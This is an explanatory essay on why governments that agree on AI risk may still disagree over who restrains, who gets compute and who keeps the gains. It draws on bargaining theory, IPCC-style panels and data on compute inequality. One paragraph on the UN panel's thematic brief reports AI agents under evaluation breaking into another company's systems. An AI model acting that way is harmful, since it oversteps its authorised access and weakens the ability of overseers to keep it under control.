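# Distributional disputes in international AI agreements

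## What is a distributional dispute, and how does it differ from a dispute over facts?

A distributional dispute is a disagreement over how to divide gains, costs or rights that would remain even if all sides agreed on the facts. In negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI), such disputes concern who may build and use the most capable systems, who has to hold back for safety, and who keeps the proceeds. Some of the most visible diplomatic work on AI has instead sought a common view of the evidence. Around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed a joint scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and in 2025 the United Nations (UN) created a standing panel of experts. It is unclear whether governments that shared an estimate of the danger would then agree on limits.

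Suppose two governments both put the chance of a catastrophe from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) at one in ten over the coming decade, and both believe that a long halt to the largest training runs would reduce it to one in twenty. Companies in one country are a year ahead of companies in the other. The leading country's government proposes that everyone stop now, which would preserve its advantage. The other government proposes that the leader stop now and that its own country stop only after catching up. Even if both agree that the two schemes would lower the risk by the same amount, they still disagree about which to adopt, and a more precise estimate of the danger would give neither a reason to yield.

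Something close to this happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow itself down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay also asked Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment for making them, and that China's commerce ministry objected. Beijing rejected the plan while releasing an updated AI risk framework of its own, according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited experts who read the American calls for a slowdown as a way of containing China, a view one can hold while still thinking the technology dangerous.

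The real case is less clear-cut than the invented one, because Washington did not share Amodei's estimate either. Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" raising scenarios that will not happen, and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. Disbelief in those scenarios and rivalry with China both supported the same position, so it is hard to know which of them explains it.

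### Facts, shares and values

A dispute over facts is one that would end if all sides accepted the same evidence and probabilities. If two governments disagree only about whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, good enough laboratory trials would end the dispute. In a distributional dispute, or dispute over shares, each party wants more of the same good or wants the other to carry more of a burden. In a dispute over values, the parties rank outcomes differently. A government that puts privacy above public order will want tighter limits on AI surveillance than one with the opposite ranking, whatever either believes about how well the cameras work.

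A dispute is over facts if it would end once both sides agreed on the probabilities. If it would continue, imagining the parties trading places helps show whether they disagree over shares or values. The two governments in the invented case would also trade arguments, because each proposal suits a country's position as leader or laggard. A government that objects to surveillance on principle would keep objecting. Disputes over shares and values can still overlap, because people argue over shares in the language of fairness, sometimes sincerely.

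"Probabilities" here covers the danger, what each country would lose from a pause, how large the gains from AI will be, and whether the other side would cheat. Suspicion of cheating therefore counts as a dispute over facts, but no scientific assessment of AI would settle it, because the disputed fact is what a rival government intends or can hide. A negotiation can therefore fail for reasons other than a dispute over shares or a lack of scientific evidence.

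The test also depends on beliefs that outsiders cannot see. A government that stands to lose from a cap has a reason to profess doubt about the risk, since doubt is easier to defend in public than self-interest. Its response to stronger evidence is a useful but imperfect sign of its motives. If it drops its doubt and immediately raises another objection, it probably had other reasons all along.

### Tornadoes, abortion and the size of the basement

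The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. drew a related distinction in "Values", the fourth chapter of *The Honest Broker* (2007). He used a thought experiment to show that the role of science in a decision depends on how far people share values and how uncertain they are. The reader is in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and the group must decide whether to shelter in the basement. Everyone wants to survive, so they need to know where the storm will strike, when and how hard. The same people then have to decide whether their community should permit abortion, and no amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides together.

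Pielke called these situations "tornado politics" and "abortion politics". The economist David Pannell contrasted them in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell Discussions, 2007). In tornado politics people use information to compare their options and want comprehensive analysis, whereas in abortion politics they use it to justify decisions they have already made, so selective analysis serves them better. According to Pielke, scientists get into trouble when they treat abortion politics as if it were tornado politics, because each side then brings its preferences into the scientific debate without acknowledging them. Pannell offered climate change as an obvious example.

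Distributional disputes fit neither of Pielke's two cases well. Suppose a tornado is approaching an auditorium whose basement holds only thirty of the people inside. Everyone accepts the forecast and wants to live, so this should be tornado politics, but they will still quarrel over who gets a place in the basement. A better forecast would not settle that quarrel. The quarrel could also spread to the forecast itself, with those at the back of the queue finding reasons to think the storm will miss. Pielke's warning about politicised science therefore applies to conflicts over shares as much as to conflicts over values.

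A good objection to drawing the line too firmly, made in an American Scientist review of the book (2008), is that the boundary between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. Climate research showed that habits people had regarded as private choices had costs to others. New techniques for reprogramming cells promised to defuse the controversy over embryonic stem cells by offering a substitute that fewer people objected to. The reviewer added that experts sometimes help by narrowing the choice, as Britain's Warnock Commission did in 1984 when it proposed permitting research on embryos only up to the fourteenth day.

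Agreement on existing facts doesn't settle a distributional dispute, but new knowledge can change what there is to divide. If people sheltering from a storm are arguing over space in a crowded basement, finding a second room ends the argument, even though nobody has changed their mind about the storm. Similarly, if every country could use a new safety technique without losing its position, much of the argument over who must slow down would disappear.

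Most real disputes combine several kinds of disagreement. A government may refuse a cap on AI training partly because it doubts the danger, partly because the cap would keep it behind a rival, and partly because it thinks technological independence is worth some risk. Calling the whole refusal "factual" or "distributional" would be a mistake. The important reasons are those whose removal would change the decision.

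### Three disputes over AI

The distributional disputes over AI concern access and development, the costs of restraint, and the division of compute and gains.

Disputes over access and development concern who is allowed to use and build advanced AI, and who has the means to. Governments without leading AI companies want to use the most capable models, adapt them and perhaps build rivals to them, but the companies and states that control those models have commercial and security reasons to refuse. Many of these governments belong to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which often negotiate together but don't hold a single position. The concern extends beyond that group. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop of the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's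 Martin School, observed that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries more worried about failing to benefit from the technology or own any of it, including low-income countries, China and France.

Restraint means any agreed or imposed limit on developing, training or spreading advanced AI, such as a cap, a pause, a licence or an export control. These limits rarely affect everyone equally. A pause most hurts those who were about to release something valuable or catch up, and an export control deprives buyers of a supply and sellers of a market.

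The division of compute and gains concerns how much of the world's compute (the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI models) each country has, and how much of the resulting income it keeps. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the economic benefits of commercial AI could go primarily to developed countries. The three disputes overlap. For example, Amodei's proposal to withhold chips from China was both a form of restraint and a proposal about who should have compute.

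### The case for an IPCC for AI

Several of the best-known proposals for international AI institutions start instead from the view that governments cannot act together because neither they nor the experts they consult agree on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. These proposals recommend a scientific panel, a standing body of experts that assesses evidence for governments without prescribing policy. The panel would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no fundamental research of its own but periodically summarizes what scientists know and do not know about the climate.

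In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that before regulating AI, the world had to deal with lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of what AI is, how fast it is moving and where the main risks lie. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a design for such a body, with Amodei among the seven signatories. The panel would begin as a purely fact-finding exercise, cover only safety and security, and avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy. If it succeeded, it could "pave the way for further cooperation".

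Ho and colleagues gave the reasoning in more detail when they proposed a Commission on Frontier AI. Experts disagree widely about the opportunities and dangers of AI, and the disagreement may grow as its effects multiply, which would hinder collective action. Some dangers may also call for international action before they materialise, and governments will find it hard to prepare without an accepted account of how the technology could develop. A consensus among an internationally representative group of experts could therefore be a promising first step, partly because it might create a shared desire to address the risks. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with climate science, where the IPCC assessment they cited drew on 14,000 papers. They also wanted a clear separation between the experts and policymakers, whose states might favour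 different policies for political and economic reasons.

Pouget and colleagues conceded more than this. They wrote that a shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, but that it does not guarantee cooperation. Their paper opens with the observation that managing AI's risks will require coordination among actors with different "interests, values, and perceptions". These correspond closely to disputes over shares, values and facts, and a scientific assessment directly addresses only perceptions.

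The proposals therefore do not assume that science is sufficient. The claim that agreement needs shared science is weaker than the claim that missing consensus is what now holds AI agreements back, and that a good panel would remove the obstacle. The stronger claim can be tested. If it is right, governments whose risk estimates converge should move towards common limits, even where those limits burden some governments more than others. If disputes over shares are the larger obstacle, the estimates can converge while the bargaining stays roughly where it was. One early observation fits the second pattern, though it does not prove much. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that in November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but did not call for slowing down. Some readers took the warning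 as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### The UN panel and what its mandate leaves out

The world now has a body much like that one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An advisory group to the UN Secretary-General proposed it, and member states accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly fixed the panel's form in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, and the members elected the computer scientist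 Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and the journalist Maria Ressa, of the Philippines, as co-chairs.

Critics and supporters were quick to call the UN's AI panel an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), but the resemblance is partial. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the differences in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The AI panel has no such plenary and writes its own procedures. Although the panel is a fact-finding body, countries disagreed over who should have how much say in it. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, for guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts, while the Global North opposed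 any channel for government influence.

The resolution asks for one annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with shorter thematic briefs as needed, and excludes military uses of AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The experts can therefore describe a distribution without recommending a different one. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its preliminary report of July, cited an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, but how large that share should be is a policy question. The experts also said they could not yet draw confident conclusions about economy-wide productivity gains, so governments would have to argue over how to divide gains of unknown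 size.

Findings about danger have the same limit. The panel's first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The experts concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people can reliably keep such agents under control. That finding may well raise a government's estimate of the risk, but it does not determine whose developers should stop first or who should compensate them.

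There are good reasons to leave those choices out. The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity, so they cannot commit any state to a sacrifice. If they recommended one, the states that stood to lose would have a motive to attack the science along with the recommendation. Resolution 79/325 assigns part of the distributional agenda to a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss issues including gaps in capacity and developing countries' access to AI applications and high-performance computing. The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days and has no power to regulate or enforce, so governments must still negotiate any division of gains and burdens.

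## Why can states that agree on the danger still fail to reach a deal?

Governments that accept the same estimate of the danger still need a deal that they all prefer to no deal. The set of such deals is called the bargaining range. It can be empty even when every government is worried, and if it contains many deals, the governments can disagree about which to choose.

### A deal that costs 30

In a simple example, two states face a catastrophe that would cost each of them 100 units of wealth. They agree on its probability, p, so without a deal each expects to lose p × 100. A deal would remove the risk at a total cost of 30 units, which the states can divide as they like. Neither will pay more than it expects to lose without the deal.

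| Shared estimate (p) | Most that each will pay | Most that both will pay together | Payments by one state that both accept | Units in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | none | no deal exists |
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 10 to 20 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 80 | 0 to 30 | 30 |

At p = 0.1 the two states together would pay at most 20, which does not cover the bill of 30, so no deal is possible. A deal first becomes possible at p = 0.15, where their limits add up to exactly 30. At p = 0.2 they would pay up to 40, and they quarrel over the extra 10 units. One could pay 10 and the other 20, or the reverse, or anything in between. At p = 0.4 either state would rather pay the whole bill than go without a deal. Both would then accept any split, so they quarrel over all 30 units, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will pay for everything.

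A higher shared estimate of the risk therefore creates a range of deals both governments would accept, but also gives them more to fight over. If a scientific panel raised both governments' estimates from 0.1 to 0.2, it would make a deal possible, as the panel's advocates hope, but it would also start a new dispute over the deal's terms.

The two states can reach a deal even if they disagree about the danger. Suppose one believes that p is 0.4 and the other that it is 0.05. The sceptic will pay at most 5, so the worried state must pay at least 25 for a deal, which is well within its limit of 40. If the restraint itself costs each state 15, the worried state must give the sceptic at least 10. This transfer is a side payment, meaning money, technology or another good given to a party so that it accepts a deal. Here it makes a deal possible even though scientists have not settled the disagreement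 about p.

By the same arithmetic, governments have another reason to say they doubt the danger. A state that privately puts the risk at 0.4 would pay 15 under an equal split, but only 5 if it could convince its partner that it puts the risk at 0.05.

### Agreeing on what to avoid

The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), found disputes of this kind in the history of radio, telephones and satellites. Scholars of international institutions had mostly explained failed cooperation as a kind of market failure, in which states miss an outcome that would benefit all of them because they lack information or cannot monitor one another. A well-designed institution can then help everyone. Krasner thought the states in his cases were instead choosing among points on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no party can do better without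 another doing worse. In the example, every split of the 30 units lies on that frontier.

Allocating the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, because states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for all of them. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much power they had. States still wanted to avoid the same outcomes, but they now disagreed about which alternative was best, and relative bargaining power largely decided the result. No common rules emerged for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, where power was very unequal and states also disagreed on principles. The stronger states did as they pleased in both areas.

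Krasner's cases only partly match the AI problem. Once two countries have agreed on a telephone standard, neither gains much by secretly abandoning it, but a government that has promised to limit its training runs might gain a great deal by breaking its promise. A theory of AI agreements therefore has to cover cheating as well as the choice of terms.

### Why a lasting deal can be harder to strike

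Scholars had tended to assume that states struggle either to agree on terms or to deter cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves both problems, one after the other, and modeled how they interact.

Two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. In the bargaining phase, each holds out for the deal it prefers, and both suffer from the lack of cooperation until one gives in. In the enforcement phase that follows, each state can gain for a while by cheating, but if the other detects it, both stop cooperating permanently.

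Much depends on the "shadow of the future", which is how heavily future gains and losses weigh in today's decisions. Fearon measured it by a discount rate, r, the rate at which a state marks down what it will receive later. A low rate means a long shadow. If cheating pays a state a units a year until its partner notices, going without a deal costs it c units a year, and the deal gives it z units a year, then it will keep its word as long as

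r × (time needed to detect cheating) ≤ ln[(a + c) ÷ (a − z)].

With a = 2, c = 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a deal that gives each side half a unit a year will hold if each can detect cheating within about seven years. If the deal gives one side 0.9 and the other 0.1, the disadvantaged side is more tempted to cheat, and its partner has to be able to catch it within about four and a half years. Patience and good monitoring therefore make more deals enforceable, including lopsided ones. But better verification can also create a dispute over which deal to choose, by making both enforceable. In Fearon's model, when only one of the two deals can hold, the states have nothing to bargain over, and the side that dislikes it concedes at once.

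The long shadow that helps enforcement also prolongs the fight. Let D be what a state gains each year by getting its favourite deal instead of the other one. Let G be what the two states together would gain each year, compared with no deal, if each had to accept the deal it likes less. When the dispute does not end immediately, the average wait in Fearon's model is

D ÷ (r × G).

In his illustration, winning is 20% better than losing, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the model's slowest equilibrium (a pattern of play that neither side gains by departing from), the states wait one year on average and have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait and lowers that chance to 39%. Patient states mind waiting less, and they value the better terms more because they will live under them for longer.

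The formula also implies that a higher shared estimate of the risk shortens the standoff only if the states' demands do not grow with it. If the amounts in the earlier example are yearly, and each state proposes that it pay 12 and its rival 18, the average standoff lasts 15 years at p = 0.2 and a discount rate of 10%. At p = 0.4, the same proposals lead to an average standoff of about 16 months, because each year without a deal costs so much more. But if each state responds to the greater danger by demanding that the other pay all 30, the average returns to 15 years.

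Fearon's model allowed states only two possible deals, while real negotiators can propose any number of compromises, so these numbers are not forecasts. He also noted that in talks among several parties, a state that holds out risks the others signing without it. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. Such a threat works only if the agreement would still be useful without the state that is holding out. A limit on frontier AI that left out the United States or China would achieve little, so those two can hold out more safely than most states.

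### Trade rounds and the early arms race

Trade negotiations fit the model fairly well. In the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon found little sign that fear of cheating was the main obstacle in this round or the two before it. He argued that governments bargained hard because they expected the terms to bind them.

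A selection effect limits what such cases can show. States that expect any deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so they talk about monitoring, sign something vague or do not negotiate at all. Scholars who study only serious negotiations will therefore find many quarrels over shares and few over cheating. If governments have hardly argued over how to divide the burden of an AI treaty, the reason may be that they do not believe anyone could enforce one.

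Fearon looked at American and Soviet arms control over two decades, including the years without serious talks. In the 1950s Moscow refused inspections on its soil, and Washington said it could not trust an agreement without them. Serious bargaining began when monitoring became easier. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to negotiate over missiles. In the SALT I talks, which produced agreements in 1972, the main obstacle was who would back down on which missiles to count and how many defensive systems to allow.

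Problems with monitoring only partly explain the failure to reach a deal. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon read this as the reasoning of a government holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded from the same period that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. If he was right, there was no deal that both sides would have accepted. The two readings are hard to tell apart, because a government waiting for a better deal and one that wants no deal both reject the offer in front of them. Anyone trying to interpret an American or Chinese refusal to slow AI development has the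 same difficulty.

### How a quarrel over shares affects information

The states discussed so far know how dangerous the technology is. If states are still finding out, a dispute over shares can make it harder for them to learn this. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the Forms of International Cooperation*, studied a game in which two players gain only if they make the same move, and each has some private evidence about which move is better. Their interests sometimes coincide, but at other times they prefer different moves. Honest reports of their evidence would let them choose well whenever their interests coincided. But the reports influence the choice, so a player that suspects a conflict of interest has a reason to slant its report.

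Letting one player lead can settle the conflict. The other player follows because failing to coordinate would be worse for it, but it then withholds evidence that the leader could use to exploit it. Morrow concluded that a cooperative arrangement can solve either the distribution problem or the information problem, but not both.

Suppose two governments were choosing a common safety test for AI models, and each had results from its own laboratories. A government whose companies could pass one test more cheaply might share only the results that favoured that test. This is one reason to keep a scientific panel away from decisions about who pays. Separation would only partly help, because governments can choose what to tell the panel and know that negotiators will use its findings.

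Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), also treated distribution and uncertainty as separate problems, and asked how states would design institutions to cope with each. Their example of a distribution problem is the salmon catch off the west coast of North America. In their simplified version, Canada and the United States know the total catch and have only to decide how to split it. The paper distinguished three kinds of uncertainty, which are uncertainty about the world, about what other states are doing and about what other states want.

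| Problem | What it could mean for AI | Design that Koremenos and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Who may use how much compute under a cap | More members, more issues in the package, terms that can change |
| Uncertainty about the world | How dangerous a new model is | A central body to gather and pool information, flexible terms, vetoes |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | Whether a rival is hiding a training run | Centralised information about what members do |
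| Uncertainty about preferences | Whether a rival wants safety or dominance | Entry conditions that only committed members will accept |

Koremenos and colleagues called these expectations conjectures and did not formally derive them. A scientific panel is a remedy for uncertainty about the world, while the problems in the other rows of the table need different institutions.

Some of the remedies also conflict. A small group is easier to hold together when cheating is the main worry, because members can limit the benefits to those who comply, but a larger group offers more ways to balance gains and losses when the main problem is distribution. Similarly, shorter, renewable agreements lower the stakes of each round of bargaining, which is attractive for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but every renewal gives members a chance to demand a larger share.

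### If there is a surplus, why not split it?

A conflict over shares is not enough, by itself, to explain why a deal fails. At p = 0.2, the two states in the first example can share a gain of 10 units if they agree and get nothing if they don't, so both would do better with five each than with no deal. This reasoning is in the spirit of the Coase theorem, which holds that private bargaining can resolve conflicts over harmful side effects. Bargaining theory also supports it. As Fearon acknowledged, in models where the parties know each other's interests and can propose any division they like, they typically agree at once, however patient they are.

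Morrow pointed out that the theorem assumes already defined property rights, perfect information and costless bargaining. Choosing the property rights is itself a distributional problem. No treaty settles whether a country is entitled to train any AI model or to be protected from the risks of other countries' models. If the first right prevails, those who want restraint have to pay for it, and if the second prevails, the developers do. Still, the two states in the example could also settle that dispute by splitting the 10 units, so the objection stands unless something else prevents the split.

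Private information can prevent a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. Part of his answer was that each state knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to misrepresent them.

The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose both states accept that p is 0.2, but the second does not know whether a catastrophe would cost the first 100 units or 60. The first will therefore pay up to either 20 or 12. The second will pay up to 20 itself and can make a single final offer. If it asks the first to pay 12, it is certain to get a deal but gains only 2. If it asks for 20, it gains 10, but only if the first's limit is 20. The second does better on average by asking for 20 whenever it thinks the chance of the higher limit is above one in five. If the first's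 limit is in fact 12, the talks then fail, although a deal would have left 2 units to share.

If states can make more than one round of offers, they may reach a deal late rather than not at all, because a state can hold out to show that it can bear the wait. In a version of Fearon's 1998 model with private information, a state concedes immediately if it loses twice as much from each year without a deal as it would gain from the better terms. A state that loses only one and a half times as much as it would gain holds out for about four years at a discount rate of 10%. Private information is therefore a strong reply to Coase. Research on AI can do little to reveal the worst terms another government would accept.

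A lack of enforcement can explain failure just as well as a dispute over how to divide the gains. If each state can take the benefits of the deal while secretly dodging its costs, the deal can't be relied on to produce the surplus of 10. Side payments have the same weakness. A state paid in advance may keep training models, and one that stops first may never be paid. Paying in instalments reduces the problem if each side can check what the other has done before continuing. In such cases, weak verification blocks the deal, and a fairer split would help only to the extent that it made cheating less tempting.

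Indivisible goods are a less convincing explanation for why states fail to reach a deal. There may be only one first place in a race to build a powerful AI system, but the winner could share access or income with the loser. States can also add other issues to a negotiation, as they did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Fearon thought most things states bargain over could be divided in many ways. The exception he noted was state power in a civil war, which is hard to share because whoever gains control of the government can break its promises to the rest. Likewise, if first place in AI turns out to be indivisible, it will probably be because nobody trusts the winner to share.

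A domestic veto can win a state better terms, but vetoes in both states can prevent a deal. If one state's legislature will approve a payment of at most 12, the range in the example shrinks from 10–20 to 10–12, so a deal is still possible and that state pays an amount near the low end of the old range. This gives each government a reason to point to its legislature. But if both legislatures refuse to pay more than 12, their combined 24 units won't cover the bill. In principle, those who gain at home could compensate the opponents, which is Coase's argument applied within a country. In practice, building consensus among ministries and interest groups can take so much effort that leaders stop making new offers.

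### When a deal changes who is stronger

States may also refuse an equal split because they care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, as well as their own gains. Suppose that at p = 0.2 each state subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own. A state that receives s of the 10 units then values the deal at s − ½(10 − s), which is above zero only if s is more than 3.3. The same is true of its rival, so each must receive between 3.3 and 6.7 units. If each subtracts all of its rival's gain, only an equal split is left, and if each subtracts more than that, no deal is possible.

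States may worry that their partners will gain more from a deal than they do. Joseph Grieco made this concern central to the study of cooperation in a 1988 article, "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation". Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that those who stressed it had not explained why states could not divide the gains so as to keep the balance between them. His objection holds mathematically, because even states that care quite a lot about relative gains can find a split they all accept.

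Fearon agreed with Snidal on this point and restated the problem as one of broken promises, a kind of problem Robert Powell had also analysed formally. A state minds a rival's gain because the rival may use it later to extract more and cannot credibly promise not to. He thought there was little evidence of such fears in Grieco's own cases, which concerned trade between the United States and the European Community. Governments there bargained hard for advantage but did not seem to expect military threats or economic extortion.

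Suppose the two states split the surplus of 10 equally, but the deal strengthens the second state enough that it can later force the first to give up 8. The first state would gain 5 now and lose 8 later, so it refuses. It would accept if it received 8 of the 10 units at the start. If the later loss were 12, the whole surplus would be too little, and the second state would have to provide another 2 units from elsewhere in advance. Retaliation, the usual remedy for cheating, may also fail because the first state will be the weaker party by the time it has something to punish.

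Koremenos and colleagues argued that concern over relative gains should weaken as more countries join an agreement, partly because a state that falls behind one partner can move ahead of another. This may not help much with AI, because the leading developers are concentrated in two rival countries, and adding more signatories would not change what each fears from the other.

The earlier dispute between the leader and the laggard is an extreme case of this problem. By the time the laggard has caught up and is due to stop, the leader will have lost the advantage that might have made the laggard keep its promise. Money alone is a poor remedy if the lost lead would have been decisive. The states could instead take smaller steps that keep the gap between them roughly the same, provided each can see how advanced the other is.

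## How unequal is access to AI, and what do developing countries ask for?

Bargaining between a leader and a laggard leaves out most countries. Their governments have no frontier developer to restrain and few of the chips needed to create one, so they take part in AI diplomacy mainly as buyers and users. How far behind they are depends on the measure used.

### Chips, models and seats at the table

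According to the July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. That 10% includes the shares of Britain, Germany and Japan, so developing countries other than China have only part of it.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) calculated these shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from about 500 systems that they found in company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. They included a system if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful one then running, so the dataset is not exactly a list of the top 500. By their estimate, it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2025. They thought the split between countries was still broadly representative,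 but warned that it could change dramatically.

A data centre's location does not show who owns or uses it. A developer in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia, and an American company can own a data centre in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership instead, excluding chips smuggled into China. By its calculation, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership does not show who uses the chips either, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they train on. A data centre's location affects which government can regulate it, and its ownership affects which company chooses its customers. Neither location nor ownership shows how much computing power people in Africa or South Asia rent, which would be the most direct measure of access.

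Catching up is hard because the world's computing capacity is growing so fast. It has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a country that doubled its capacity every year would have less than a quarter of its original share of the world total after three years. The largest system that Pilz and colleagues found, belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew as much power as 250,000 households.

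The count of AI models is less certain than the count of chips. The UN panel credited American institutions with 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones with 35 and the rest of the world with 13. The AI Index, which the panel cites as its source, lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for third-placed South Korea. The counts probably differ because the index used a February 2026 copy of a database that Epoch AI keeps adding to. The American share is a little over half on either count.

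Epoch AI's staff choose the models in its database by hand, looking for those that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. A small model that served Hausa speakers well would probably not be included. Each model also counts once, whatever it cost to train, so counting models understates concentration at the frontier. Dror Poleg weighted the same database by training compute in an August 2026 chart and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the compute.

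The panel's third figure is about political participation and comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Its *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) described existing initiatives as fragmented and dominated by developed countries. The count predates the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue. It also measures attendance, which is a poor guide to influence because a country can attend every meeting without changing anything.

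Developing countries are no longer silent on AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly debate in September 2026, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The panel reported that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy, though Stanford HAI found that lower-income economies were now adopting them especially quickly.

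### From access to income

Access to AI does not by itself make a country richer. The UN panel described a chain that runs from the technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes. Access means that people can reach a model through an internet connection and a cloud service. Adoption means that a clinic, farm or firm builds the model into its work, which takes skills, usable data and new procedures. Diffusion is the uneven spread from the first adopters to other firms, sectors and regions. Productivity and wages across the economy depend on how far that spread goes.

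Poorer countries can fall behind at every stage, starting with access, since a quarter of the world's people are still offline. At later stages, they often lack something other than AI, such as doctors. In India, an AI system has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands of them from going blind. This was possible because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. In a district without eye doctors, the same software would have diagnosed people, but few would have been treated. The panel drew a parallel with electricity, which reached factories decades before it made them clearly more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

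Estimates of how much poorer countries could gain from AI vary widely. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News cites two. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade under the right conditions. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in ten years if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills.

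These two estimates are far apart. A gain of 4% over ten years adds about 0.4% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about seven times larger in a century, and doing that in a decade would take growth of roughly 22% a year. "Development" can mean health and schooling as well as income, so the World Bank may not have had anything like 22% growth in mind. But a finance minister deciding how much to give up for access to AI would act very differently depending on which estimate they used.

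Forecasts for richer economies also vary widely. According to the panel, cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one model of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. Most of the underlying research comes from advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. The IMF has also found that emerging and developing economies have fewer jobs exposed to AI and are less ready to use it. Low exposure protects some workers from disruption but also limits the gains.

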